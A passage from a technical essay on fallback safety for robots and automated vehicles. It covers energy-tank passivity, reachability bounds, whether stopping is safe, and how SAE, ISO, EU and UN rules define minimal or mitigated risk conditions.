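
The last term pushes in the direction of motion and so adds energy, which the device's own damping b has to absorb. *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020), a review of systems in which an operator feels the forces on a remote robot, gives the condition as b > KT/2 + B, where B is the damping programmed into the wall. With K = 1,000 N/m and T = 1 ms, KT/2 is 0.5 N·s/m. By the same approximation, a further transmission delay of 50 ms would add 50 N·s/m to the required damping.

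Passivity guarantees can also depend on the robot's surroundings. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that responds to contact as if it had a mass chosen in software. The passivity proof works for any such mass in continuous time, but with sampling, the mass must exceed a minimum that depends on the control period and the stiffness of whatever the robot touches. The engineer therefore needs some knowledge of the environment, which passivity was supposed to make unnecessary.

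Other sources of energy are easy to overlook. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) mentions contacts that switch on and off, robots whose stiffness changes during a task, and tracking controllers that build up energy when something blocks their path. If a controller raises a simulated spring's stiffness from 100 to 500 N/m while the spring is stretched 5 cm, it adds ½ × 400 × 0.05² = 0.5 J without moving anything.

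Extra damping does not always help. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) studies actuators with a spring between the motor and the load. If their controllers respond to accumulated past errors, too much physical damping can make the system lose passivity. An engineer who leaves the damping out of the model will miss this condition.

### From an energy limit to a safety limit

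Califano and colleagues stress that passivity is different from safety, because a full tank can release all its energy in a short burst. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) adds that a tank has no effect on the controller until the tank is empty, so the passivity proof may mean little in practice. A tank holding 1,000 J satisfies the definition of passivity but would let a 1 kg mass reach 45 m/s.

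In *PaCo-VLA*, Cao, Li and You (2026) measured passivity and contact forces separately. A neural network uses camera images and natural-language instructions to propose how stiff, heavy and damped a robot arm should feel. A shield adjusts these proposals to keep the arm passive, and draws energy from a tank for any increase in stiffness or simulated mass. In 1,000 tests with deliberately bad proposals, no passivity violations occurred with the shield, while 50.5% of tests without it had violations.

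They also compared six controllers on a simulated task of plugging in a connector, with 192 trials per controller. None violated passivity, but the arm with the shielded network stayed within its force and torque limits in 95.3% of trials, the lowest rate of the six.

Converting an energy limit into a force limit requires an assumption about the contact. If all of a robot's energy E goes into compressing a surface of stiffness k, the peak force is √(2Ek). One joule gives a peak of about 140 N at a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, and about 450 N at 100,000 N/m. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) chooses the tank's energy budget to meet a limit from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The tank supports a safety claim provided that the limit suits the part of the body the robot might hit.

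### How far the plant can move

Actuator limits lead to claims about position. Suppose a vehicle has position p₀ and velocity v₀, and its acceleration never exceeds A in any direction. Its velocity after t seconds differs from v₀ by at most At. Integrating again gives

‖p(T) − (p₀ + v₀T)‖ ≤ ½AT².

After T seconds the vehicle is therefore within ½AT² of where it would have been at constant velocity. If an obstacle lies a distance D straight ahead, the vehicle cannot reach it before

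T = (√(v₀² + 2AD) − v₀)/A.

Tyre grip sets such a limit for a car. On a level road, it caps acceleration at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². *Reachable Predictive Control* (Shafa, Meng and Ornik, 2025) includes this cap in its vehicle model. With μ = 1, a car at 20 m/s needs at least 2.0 seconds to reach an obstacle 60 m ahead. This bound holds even if the throttle sticks open, whereas the 3 seconds in Level 3 of the braking example relied on the assumption that the brakes never add speed.

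A speed limit works in the same way. If a machine's gearbox prevents it from moving faster than 0.25 m/s, the machine needs at least 4 seconds to cross a 1 m gap. If a person may also walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, the two could meet after 0.54 seconds.

These limits are enough for safety if the danger ends in time, for example because someone removes the obstacle or a separate device stops the plant within the remaining gap. The device's stopping distance then needs a justification. The limits are also enough if the obstacle is permanently out of range. A robot arm with a reach of 1.5 m cannot touch a person who stays 2 m away, however badly its controller behaves, as long as its base stays fixed and it does not throw anything.

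An upper limit on acceleration guarantees a minimum time before the car can become unsafe. It does not show that the car can slow down, which requires a lower limit on available braking. The upper limit can, however, show when braking cannot prevent a collision. If the limit A is 9.8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs at least v²/(2A) = 20.4 m to stop, so no braking controller can prevent a collision with an obstacle closer than that.

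Many faults leave these limits intact, since a damaged motor is usually weaker than a new one. They no longer hold when an outside force acts on the system, such as a lorry hitting a car from behind, and a change in mass can also invalidate them. For example, a drone that drops a parcel weighing half its total mass can accelerate twice as hard with the same thrust.

Predictions over many steps soon become too wide to use. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) notes that step-by-step bounds on the plant's future position grow exponentially if the dynamics can magnify small differences in the state. If each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by 1.1 and adds 1 cm, the total is 16 cm after ten steps and more than 11 m after fifty.

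### Velocities the controller can guarantee

A fallback that has to steer needs to know which motions the controller can certainly produce. Shafa and Ornik (2021), in *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, extend Ornik's method for damaged aircraft to some plants whose inputs cannot push in every direction. The plant follows

ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, with ‖u‖ ≤ 1,

and starts at x = 0. As in the one-dimensional case, the engineer knows f(0), G(0) and the limits L_f and L_G, which are called Lipschitz constants.

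The guaranteed velocity set at x contains the velocities that every plant consistent with this knowledge can produce there:

⋂ {f̂(x) + Ĝ(x)u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1},

where the intersection covers every consistent pair f̂ and Ĝ.

This set has a complicated shape, so Shafa and Ornik look for a simpler set inside it. Let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value of G(0), which measures the input's strength in the weakest direction it can push. Their Theorem 1 states that, if (L_f + L_G)‖x‖ < σ, the guaranteed velocity set contains the ball with centre f(0) and radius

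σ − L_f‖x‖ − L_G‖x‖,

restricted to the directions in which the input can push. The theorem assumes that f acts only in those directions, and that the input has independent control over each of them.

The proof works out how large an input the controller needs:

1. To produce the velocity f(0) + w at x, the input has to supply w and cancel any change in f. Together these have size at most ‖w‖ + L_f‖x‖.
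2. The input may be weaker at x than at the start, but its strength in the weakest direction is still at least σ − L_G‖x‖.
3. An input of size 1 or less is therefore enough if ‖w‖ + L_f‖x‖ ≤ σ − L_G‖x‖, which rearranges to the radius in the theorem.

If σ = 2 and both Lipschitz constants are 0.5, the radius is 2 − ‖x‖, so it is 1 at a distance of 1 from the origin and 0 at a distance of 2. With f(0) = 0, a plant that moves straight outwards at the highest guaranteed speed travels 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ) in t seconds. It gets to 1.26 after one second and 1.90 after three, but never reaches 2.

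Now suppose a steady drift gives f(0) a size of 0.5. Some input is guaranteed to hold the plant still only where the ball includes zero velocity, which is within a distance of 1.5. If a path uses only guaranteed velocities, avoids every obstacle and ends within that distance, some input will take the plant along the path and keep it at the end. This guarantees safety as long as the dynamics do not change with time.

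The engineer's incomplete knowledge limits the guaranteed range. In a one-dimensional example, Ornik calculated a guaranteed region that never extends more than 5/8 from the start and showed that the assumptions do not support a larger one, even though the actual plant could travel any distance in one direction.

### A spinning quadrotor and a diverted aircraft

Shafa and Ornik apply the theorem to a simulated quadrotor that is rolling at 15 radians per second and pitching at 10 after a collision. It must stop both rotations to land safely. They set each Lipschitz constant to 1 and calculate a guaranteed radius of 111 − 2‖x‖, where x is the change in the two rotation rates. At zero rotation, which is 18 rad/s from the starting rates, the radius is still 75. They conclude that some input stops both rotations within 0.25 seconds, whatever the true dynamics, provided their assumptions hold.

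This conclusion depends heavily on the quadrotor's moment of inertia. The paper uses 0.009 kg m², but the masses and lengths it lists give 0.054. With that value, the radius would start at only 18.5, and even with the same Lipschitz constants it would reach zero about 9.3 rad/s from the starting point. The theorem would then not guarantee that the quadrotor can stop rotating.

The theorem also does not cover the quadrotor's angles or position, because the inputs affect them only indirectly. If the roll rate falls steadily to zero over 0.25 seconds, the quadrotor still turns by more than 100 degrees, and it could stop rotating while almost upside down and close to the ground.

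Ornik's example of the pilot choosing an airport does concern position. The aircraft can fly in any horizontal direction but is gradually losing control power. In the example's units, the controls initially provide a speed of 1 and the wind adds 0.2. The pilot assumes that wind changes and actuator wear together reduce the guaranteed speed by at most 0.3 per unit of time. At time T, the aircraft can certainly be anywhere within

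T − 0.15T²

of the point to which the initial wind would have carried it. This radius grows to 1.67 at T = 10/3, when the guaranteed speed reaches zero. The actuators in the simulation wear out half as fast as the pilot assumes and keep working until T = 10, so the aircraft can in fact fly much further. But the model has no altitude or landing speed, so the guarantee is that the aircraft can get to the airport, and landing there would need a separate argument.

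### Finding the input and justifying the limits

The theorem shows that a suitable input exists for every consistent plant, but different plants may need different inputs. To find a suitable input, the controller has to relearn the local dynamics as it moves. Shafa and colleagues do this with small test inputs, then calculate which states are guaranteed to be reachable, steer to one of them and repeat. They also extend the calculation to some plants whose inputs control position only through speed and heading.

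In the simulation, a vehicle with a fragile load crossed dirt, gravel and grass, avoiding every obstacle and staying within the required 2.2 to 2.8 m/s. Each planning step covered 0.1 seconds and took about 0.08 seconds to compute. The vehicle's rolling resistance jumped between surfaces, and no Lipschitz constant allows a jump, so the theorem does not explain the successful crossings. They are still evidence that frequent relearning can work.

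Lipschitz limits can also show that some states are unreachable. *Hierarchical Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics via Predicted Reachability* (2026) divides the state space into regions and uses these limits to certify some neighbouring regions as reachable and others as unreachable. A planner can then skip routes that no plant consistent with the limits could follow.

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) estimate the limits from data instead of taking them from physics. They compare many pairs of samples, record the steepest change in each batch, and fit a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the steepest change possible. Their safety guarantee depends on three such estimates. If each is high enough with probability 0.95, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.95³, or about 0.86. These probabilities are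 exact only in the limit of very large batches.

This method requires independent samples from the whole region where the plant will operate. After a failure, the old samples describe the undamaged plant, and the new ones come from a single path. A limit from the original design may no longer apply either. Suppose a collision bends an aircraft's rudder so that it moves freely up to 10 degrees and then jams. Test inputs that move it by 5 degrees would show a normal response, and a Lipschitz constant from the undamaged design would wrongly imply that the response stays close to normal beyond 10 degrees.

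## Whether stopping or doing nothing needs a model

Steering a plant to a chosen place takes detailed knowledge of its dynamics. Stopping seems to take none, and many robots and vehicles stop when something goes wrong. The case for stopping as a fallback without a model has three premises:

- A stationary system does no harm.
- A controller can bring any system to rest.
- Stopping requires no prediction.

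If all three were true, a stop button would end the regress of fallbacks. They are nearly true for a slow floor-cleaning robot in an empty room, but at least one is false for many other plants.

### Four actions that people call stopping

Someone who says that a controller "stops" or "does nothing" may mean any of four actions:

- **Sending no command.** The effect depends on the device at the other end. Some motor drives treat silence as a command of zero, and others repeat the last command.
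- **Holding the last command.** The actuators keep their latest setting, whatever the plant does next.
- **Cutting power.** Momentum, gravity and friction then determine the motion.
- **Actively braking to rest.** The controller uses the actuators to bring the speed down to zero.

The table shows what each action does to five plants, assuming that the actuators treat silence as zero.

| Plant | No command | Last command held | Power cut | Active braking |
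|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on level ice | Rolls on | May keep accelerating or turning | Rolls on | Stops after a long distance |
| Aeroplane in flight | Loses thrust and descends | Flies on until a gust upsets it | Loses thrust, and perhaps its controls | Cannot stop and stay in the air |
| Standing legged robot | Falls | Falls after the next push | Falls | Stops walking but must keep balancing |
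| Reactor cooled by a pump | Overheats | Keeps cooling at a fixed rate | Overheats | Overheats, if the pump is what stops |
| Unstable plant with a learned controller | Drifts away | Drifts away after the next disturbance | Drifts away | Returns to zero if the input is strong enough |

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

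Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop. The machine may keep moving for some time, and the company's motor drive manual, *Definitions*, warns people to stay out of the area while it coasts down. Many robot arms avoid this problem with spring-applied brakes that engage when the power fails, so cutting power also brakes the arm. The stopping distance still depends on the spring, the load and the speed.

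### Plants with no safe state of rest

A plant with dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) can stay at rest only at an equilibrium, a state x where some constant input u gives f(x, u) = 0. If the fallback cuts power, the equation must hold with u = 0.

Even a car may not be able to stop safely. Suppose the coefficient of friction on ice is 0.1. On a level road, a car at 20 m/s needs about 200 m to stop. On a 12% downhill slope, the pull of gravity along the slope is greater than the friction, so the car speeds up by about 0.2 m/s every second even with all its wheels locked.

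Whether stopping is safe depends on which part of the plant stops, as the pump-cooled reactor shows. If a tank holds a tonne of water and a reaction in it releases 420 kW of heat, the water warms by 0.1°C per second without cooling. If the pump stops at 80°C and the limit is 110°C, the operators have five minutes. Temperature is part of the state, so the state keeps changing while the pump is at rest. Closing the feed valve helps only if the material already in the tank stops reacting soon enough.

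A reinforcement-learning agent may have a null action, u = 0, but defaulting to it when the model is in doubt can be unsafe. The unstable plant ẋ = x + u from the Simplex example has |u| ≤ 1 and the safe set |x| ≤ 2. From x = 0.5, the null action lets the plant drift out of the safe set in 1.4 seconds. Holding u = −0.5 would keep it still, but if a bump moves it to 0.51, it leaves the safe set five seconds later. Full correction, u = −1, returns it to zero in 0.7 seconds, but choosing this input requires knowing which way the input pushes and roughly how hard.

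A standing legged robot behaves in much the same way. If all its mass were at the top of a one-metre stick, a small lean would double about every 0.22 seconds. ISO is drafting a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability" that could become unstable without power.

The usual emergency stops suit legged robots poorly. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, emergency shutdowns may use categories 0 and 1, but not category 2. Both permitted categories end with the power off. A legged robot could use category 1 if it first lay down or sat in a position that needs no power. But it would have to balance on the way down, and its controller needs a model of the robot to do that.

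When ISO 25785-1 was proposed, ISO had no standard, published or in development, for balancing robots in industry. Its standard for driverless trucks excludes them, its standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and its standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access, and leaves the integration of the robots into particular applications to a second part.

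### Collisions that stopping cannot prevent

Stopping also takes distance, so a collision can become unavoidable before the vehicle hits anything, as when a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. If the engineer knows how the obstacles will move, these are the states outside the largest recoverable set. To identify them, the engineer has to predict the motion of both the robot and the obstacles.

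Braking in time may not be enough if the obstacle is moving. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, considers a robot and an object approaching each other along a line. If the robot moves at v, the object at v_b, and the robot can accelerate or brake at a, it avoids a collision only if the gap is at least

(v + v_b)²/(2a).

With v = 2 m/s, v_b = 1 m/s and a = 2 m/s², this is 2.25 m, compared with 1 m for a stationary object. After stopping, the robot must also reverse until it matches the object's speed, and keep reversing for as long as the object keeps coming.

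Fraichard examined the collision avoidance methods of several robots that had guided museum visitors or carried passengers through crowds without noticeable collision problems. None of the methods guaranteed safety among moving people. He conjectured, admittedly to provoke, that collisions were avoided only because the people nearby kept clear of the robots.

### Being at rest when a collision happens

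A robot that cannot sense everything around it, or does not know where people will go, cannot guarantee that it will avoid every collision. If someone 8 m away can walk at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, after five seconds they could be anywhere within 8 m of their starting point, including where the robot is. Given enough time, the person could reach any part of the workspace, so no state guarantees a collision-free future.

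*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) uses a weaker guarantee, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". This guarantee, called passive safety, is that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. A state is passively safe if at least one way of braking would stop the robot before anything could hit it. The robot only has to predict what might happen until it stops, which makes the problem finite.

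PASSAVOID, the navigation method of Bouraine and colleagues, accepts an input only if the robot could still brake safely after applying it. If the method finds no other acceptable input, the robot carries out the next part of a braking plan that has already passed this test. PASSAVOID also treats every point on the edge of the robot's field of view as a possible moving obstacle. Bouraine and colleagues prove that a robot that starts at rest stays passively safe if no obstacle exceeds an assumed maximum speed. They note that no useful prediction is possible without such a limit.

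If every moving object were passively safe, no two would collide. But the definition counts any robot at rest as passively safe, even while something is hitting it, so it assumes that being at rest is good enough. For example, a robot that stops just round a blind corner satisfies the definition even if an approaching forklift has no room to brake.

Passive friendly safety excludes that case. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, explored both levels of safety for self-driving cars in 2009. A robot that is passively friendly also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop. If the obstacle travels at up to V, reacts within τ and can brake at b_o or more, the robot must stop at least

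τV + V²/(2b_o)

away from it. The robot's promise now depends on the obstacle's brakes and reaction time as well as its own.

### What the proofs about robot braking assume

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved these properties for a broad class of controllers. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's separate decisions with continuous motion. In their basic model, the robot may always brake, and may stay where it is once it has stopped. It may accelerate along a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than a certain minimum. For passive safety, this minimum is

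v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its minimum braking, A its maximum acceleration and ε its longest reaction time. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can move while the robot brakes. The last term covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for the whole reaction time before braking.

The table gives the minimum distance for a robot at 2 m/s with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s.

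| Property | Assumption about obstacles or ground | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Obstacles never move | 1.3 m |
| Passive safety | Obstacles move at up to 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They also react within 1 s and brake at 1.5 m/s² or more | 5.3 m |
| Passive safety on slippery ground | Obstacles move at up to 1.5 m/s, and the robot's brakes deliver at least a quarter of the commanded force | 11.1 m |

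The theorem for slippery ground assumes that braking can vary unpredictably from one control period to the next but never falls below a known fraction of the commanded braking. That fraction must be greater than zero, and as it approaches zero, the minimum distance grows without limit. Other theorems allow for errors in the measured position and speed, also within known bounds.

The proofs also assume that a robot can stay stopped. In the model, braking reduces the speed to zero and no further, and a stationary robot moves only if its controller commands acceleration. This assumption fails for a robot sliding down an icy ramp. The model also assumes that the robot follows its chosen curve while braking, which rules out a sideways skid.

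Mitsch and colleagues recognise that any model differs from the real robot, so they add a monitor that checks each new set of measurements against the model. If the measurements don't fit, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. Whether stopping is safe depends on which assumption has failed. Suppose the robot starts to brake from 2 m/s when an obstacle is 2.5 m away, which is just enough distance if the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and the obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s. If the obstacle actually approaches at 3 m/s, the robot is still moving at about 0.9 m/s when they collide. If instead the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the robot is still moving at about 1.2 m/s. Braking makes both collisions slower, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to be at rest when they happen.

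### When stopping is a sound fallback

A claim that stopping will keep a plant safe needs three conditions, each of which is an assumption about the plant or its surroundings:

1. **Rest is an equilibrium.** The plant must stay at rest under the inputs that will still be available, and small disturbances must not push it away. If the fallback cuts power, this has to be true without power.
2. **Rest is acceptable in that place.** A car stopped on a railway crossing is not safe, and neither is a person whom a stationary robot arm has pinned against a wall. Where a vehicle may stop is also a legal question.
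3. **A lower bound on stopping ability survives.** The data that refuted the primary model must be consistent with some minimum deceleration b and some maximum delay ε. If the controller does not accelerate during the delay, the plant then stops within vε + v²/(2b), and that distance has to be clear.

These conditions require much less knowledge than a full dynamics model. A warehouse robot on a level floor may satisfy all three even if its engineers no longer trust their models of its steering and load, as long as they still have a minimum figure for its braking. Without that figure, braking may still be the best available action, but nobody can say how far the robot will travel before it stops.

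Where rest is not an equilibrium, the fallback can aim for a safe pattern of activity. Bouraine and colleagues mention that an aeroplane can circle where a car would brake. At 100 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 3.5 km across, so the aeroplane needs that much clear airspace and a working model of how it turns. A legged robot can stand and balance, and a reactor can run its pump at full flow. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) cites a definition in which even a road vehicle's safe state is driving within its functional limits, at a safe speed and distance from others. All of these fallbacks use energy, so their guarantees hold only while the fuel, battery or power supply lasts.

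## Minimal risk conditions in rules for automated driving

Legal and technical rules for automated vehicles require a car that cannot continue its trip to reach a minimal risk condition. The best-known definition comes from SAE, an organisation of automotive engineers, in J3016, its document on the levels of driving automation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

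Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk in a minimal risk condition need not be objectively minimal, and that J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope. For example, stopping on a motorway may be less risky than driving on without sensors, but stopping on the hard shoulder would usually be safer still. Britain's standards body, BSI, weakened its own definition in 2020. According to its *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the January 2020 definition described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but since June 2020 the stop has only had to reduce the risk.

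J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" to separate level 3 automation from level 4. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Both levels apply within an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as dry motorways in daylight.

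When a failure is so severe that the driving system can no longer control the vehicle, J3016 assigns the response to a "failure mitigation strategy", a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. J3016 does not count this as achieving a minimal risk condition, so the main concept in these rules does not cover some of the worst failures.

### A condition that any system could meet

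J3016 allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the driving conditions. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. If any stop a system can manage counts as the minimal risk condition, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it and so qualifies as level 4. Yet a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of level 3. The circular definition resembles the lowest level in D'Ippolito and colleagues' scheme, where any behaviour satisfies the goal.

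The essay proposes two terms instead:

- The **attainable** condition is the one the car can reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The **expected** condition is the one it should reach, given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to leave its lane, so it is expected to stop there. If a collision with a deer destroys important sensors, the car could still drive to the shoulder, but the system cannot tell whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best the system can do, but it still fails to reach the expected condition.

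The distinction also applies to errors in a dynamics model. Suppose a car's brakes and steering could take it safely to the shoulder, but its model wrongly predicts a skid, so it stops in the lane. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, and the wrong model counts as a failure of the driving system. If the brakes are in fact weak, the expected condition becomes less demanding. The essay acknowledges that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle can be hard to draw, because a brake actuator, for example, might belong to either.

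### Duties to stop

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which may prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow to a standstill. Under the original 2020 version, the car stops in its lane.

*Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition. It gives detailed requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and has a category for stops on the shoulder. The aim is the safest achievable stop, which may not be the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule to achieve it, and the driving system cannot automatically return to normal operation once the manoeuvre has started.

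The ISO standard applies only once the manoeuvre begins. It does not cover how the system detects a failure and decides to stop, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore meet the standard's requirements for stopping and still detect too late that its model was wrong.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if it reaches the edge of its operational design domain or if a failure prevents the system from driving. It must stop in "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It should aim to keep its deceleration demand at or below 4 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure. UN Regulation 157 has a similar limit.

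Gentle braking gives following drivers more time. Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are both travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 13 m if the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², and about 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s².

However, the 4 m/s² limit applies to the deceleration the system requests and does not guarantee what the car achieves. At 20 m/s, a car that decelerates at 4 m/s² stops in 50 m. If its brakes deliver only half the requested deceleration, it needs 100 m, even though the system's request stays within the limit.

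*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends these rules, mainly for automated valet parking, and leaves the definition of a minimal risk condition unchanged. A car that is parking itself may travel at up to 30 km/h, and must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects that it is damaged. It may leave that condition when a driver takes over manually. China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, requires more of level 3 systems, which must be able to change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

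### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which both use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises late amendments that also replaced a remaining reference to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is closer to what the earlier definitions required, since a mitigated risk is reduced but not necessarily the lowest possible.

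There are two texts because each comes under a different treaty. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

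Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member should start a national process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, or notify the forum if it cannot.

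The new rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, and may switch on its hazard lights. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and the system's abilities. Making the outcome depend on the system's abilities brings back the circularity that the Stanford essay criticised.

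SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that the guidance state a firmer aim: a vehicle leaving its operational design domain should always try to reach a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not its design includes a human who can take over.

The reporting rules have a related gap. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, the text did not require a report if the vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend might therefore not appear in the statistics on failed fallbacks.

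### The case for leaving the end state open

The right place to stop depends on what has failed, so regulators and manufacturers have good reason not to prescribe a single place. In BSI's examples, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. A rule that always required stopping on the shoulder could make a vehicle change lanes when it could not detect other traffic.

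The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported ratification of the global regulation. It argued for requirements that set safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It also wanted those objectives to be clear enough to test, and complained that the draft called for manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios would be enough.

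A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining that the UN texts depend more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This approach can accommodate many kinds of vehicle and failure, but a fallback is then only as well supported as the assumptions in its safety case.

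### What the fallback assumes about the vehicle

The table compares what each rule requires and what the vehicle must still be able to do. The third column follows partly from the manoeuvres. For example, a car must be able to steer to reach the shoulder.

| Rule | Required or expected end state | Abilities the fallback needs | Treatment of reduced braking or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | A stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash | Enough control to stop | The condition may vary with the failure |
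| UN Regulation 157 | A standstill, originally in the lane | Braking, steering and lane perception | The car may brake harder in a severe failure |
| ISO 23793-1:2024 | A straight stop, an in-lane stop or a shoulder stop | Braking and detection, plus steering for an in-lane stop, and a clear path and a shoulder for a shoulder stop | The choice of manoeuvre depends on the vehicle's state |
| EU 2022/1426, as amended | A standstill in the safest possible place | Braking, steering, perception and somewhere to stop | The manoeuvre must take account of the remaining performance |
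| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | A full stop with the parking brake on, in a place that depends on the situation | Braking, plus whatever the chosen stopping place requires | Mainly a matter for the manufacturer's safety case |

The EU regulation comes closest to requiring a fallback that works when the dynamics model is wrong. It requires the system to diagnose its own faults and, if a failure affects braking or steering, to adapt the manoeuvre to the remaining performance. For example, if a brake circuit fails and the system detects that it can brake at only 3 m/s², it must plan its stop using that limit instead of the 6 m/s² it had before.

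This duty depends on a correct estimate of the remaining performance, which is another dynamics model. That model can be wrong even when no component has failed, for example when a car in working order drives onto ice. The EU regulation requires the system to recognise rain and snow, and the manufacturer sets the limits within which the system may drive. The regulation does not require proof that the fallback would still work if braking fell below the manufacturer's estimate by a specified amount.

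The UN guidance's list of stopping places doesn't include such a requirement either, and a promise to reach a mitigated risk condition doesn't specify the braking it depends on. A manufacturer could include the requirement in its safety case, for example by showing that the car can stop within its clear distance as long as its brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². An engineer could check this conditional guarantee against new data.

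### Manoeuvres that add risk

Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle cannot minimise risk if it stops without analysing its surroundings. Such a stop may end in a minimal risk condition, but any other manoeuvre may too. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions.

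They also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a fast lane may have reached a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state.

Brettin and colleagues consider automated cars that call a remote driver when they meet something they cannot handle, such as roadworks. If the connection fails during remote driving, the remote driver can no longer control the car and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to stop the car safely. They therefore propose adding a dedicated system for minimal risk manoeuvres and allowing remote driving only where that system can work.

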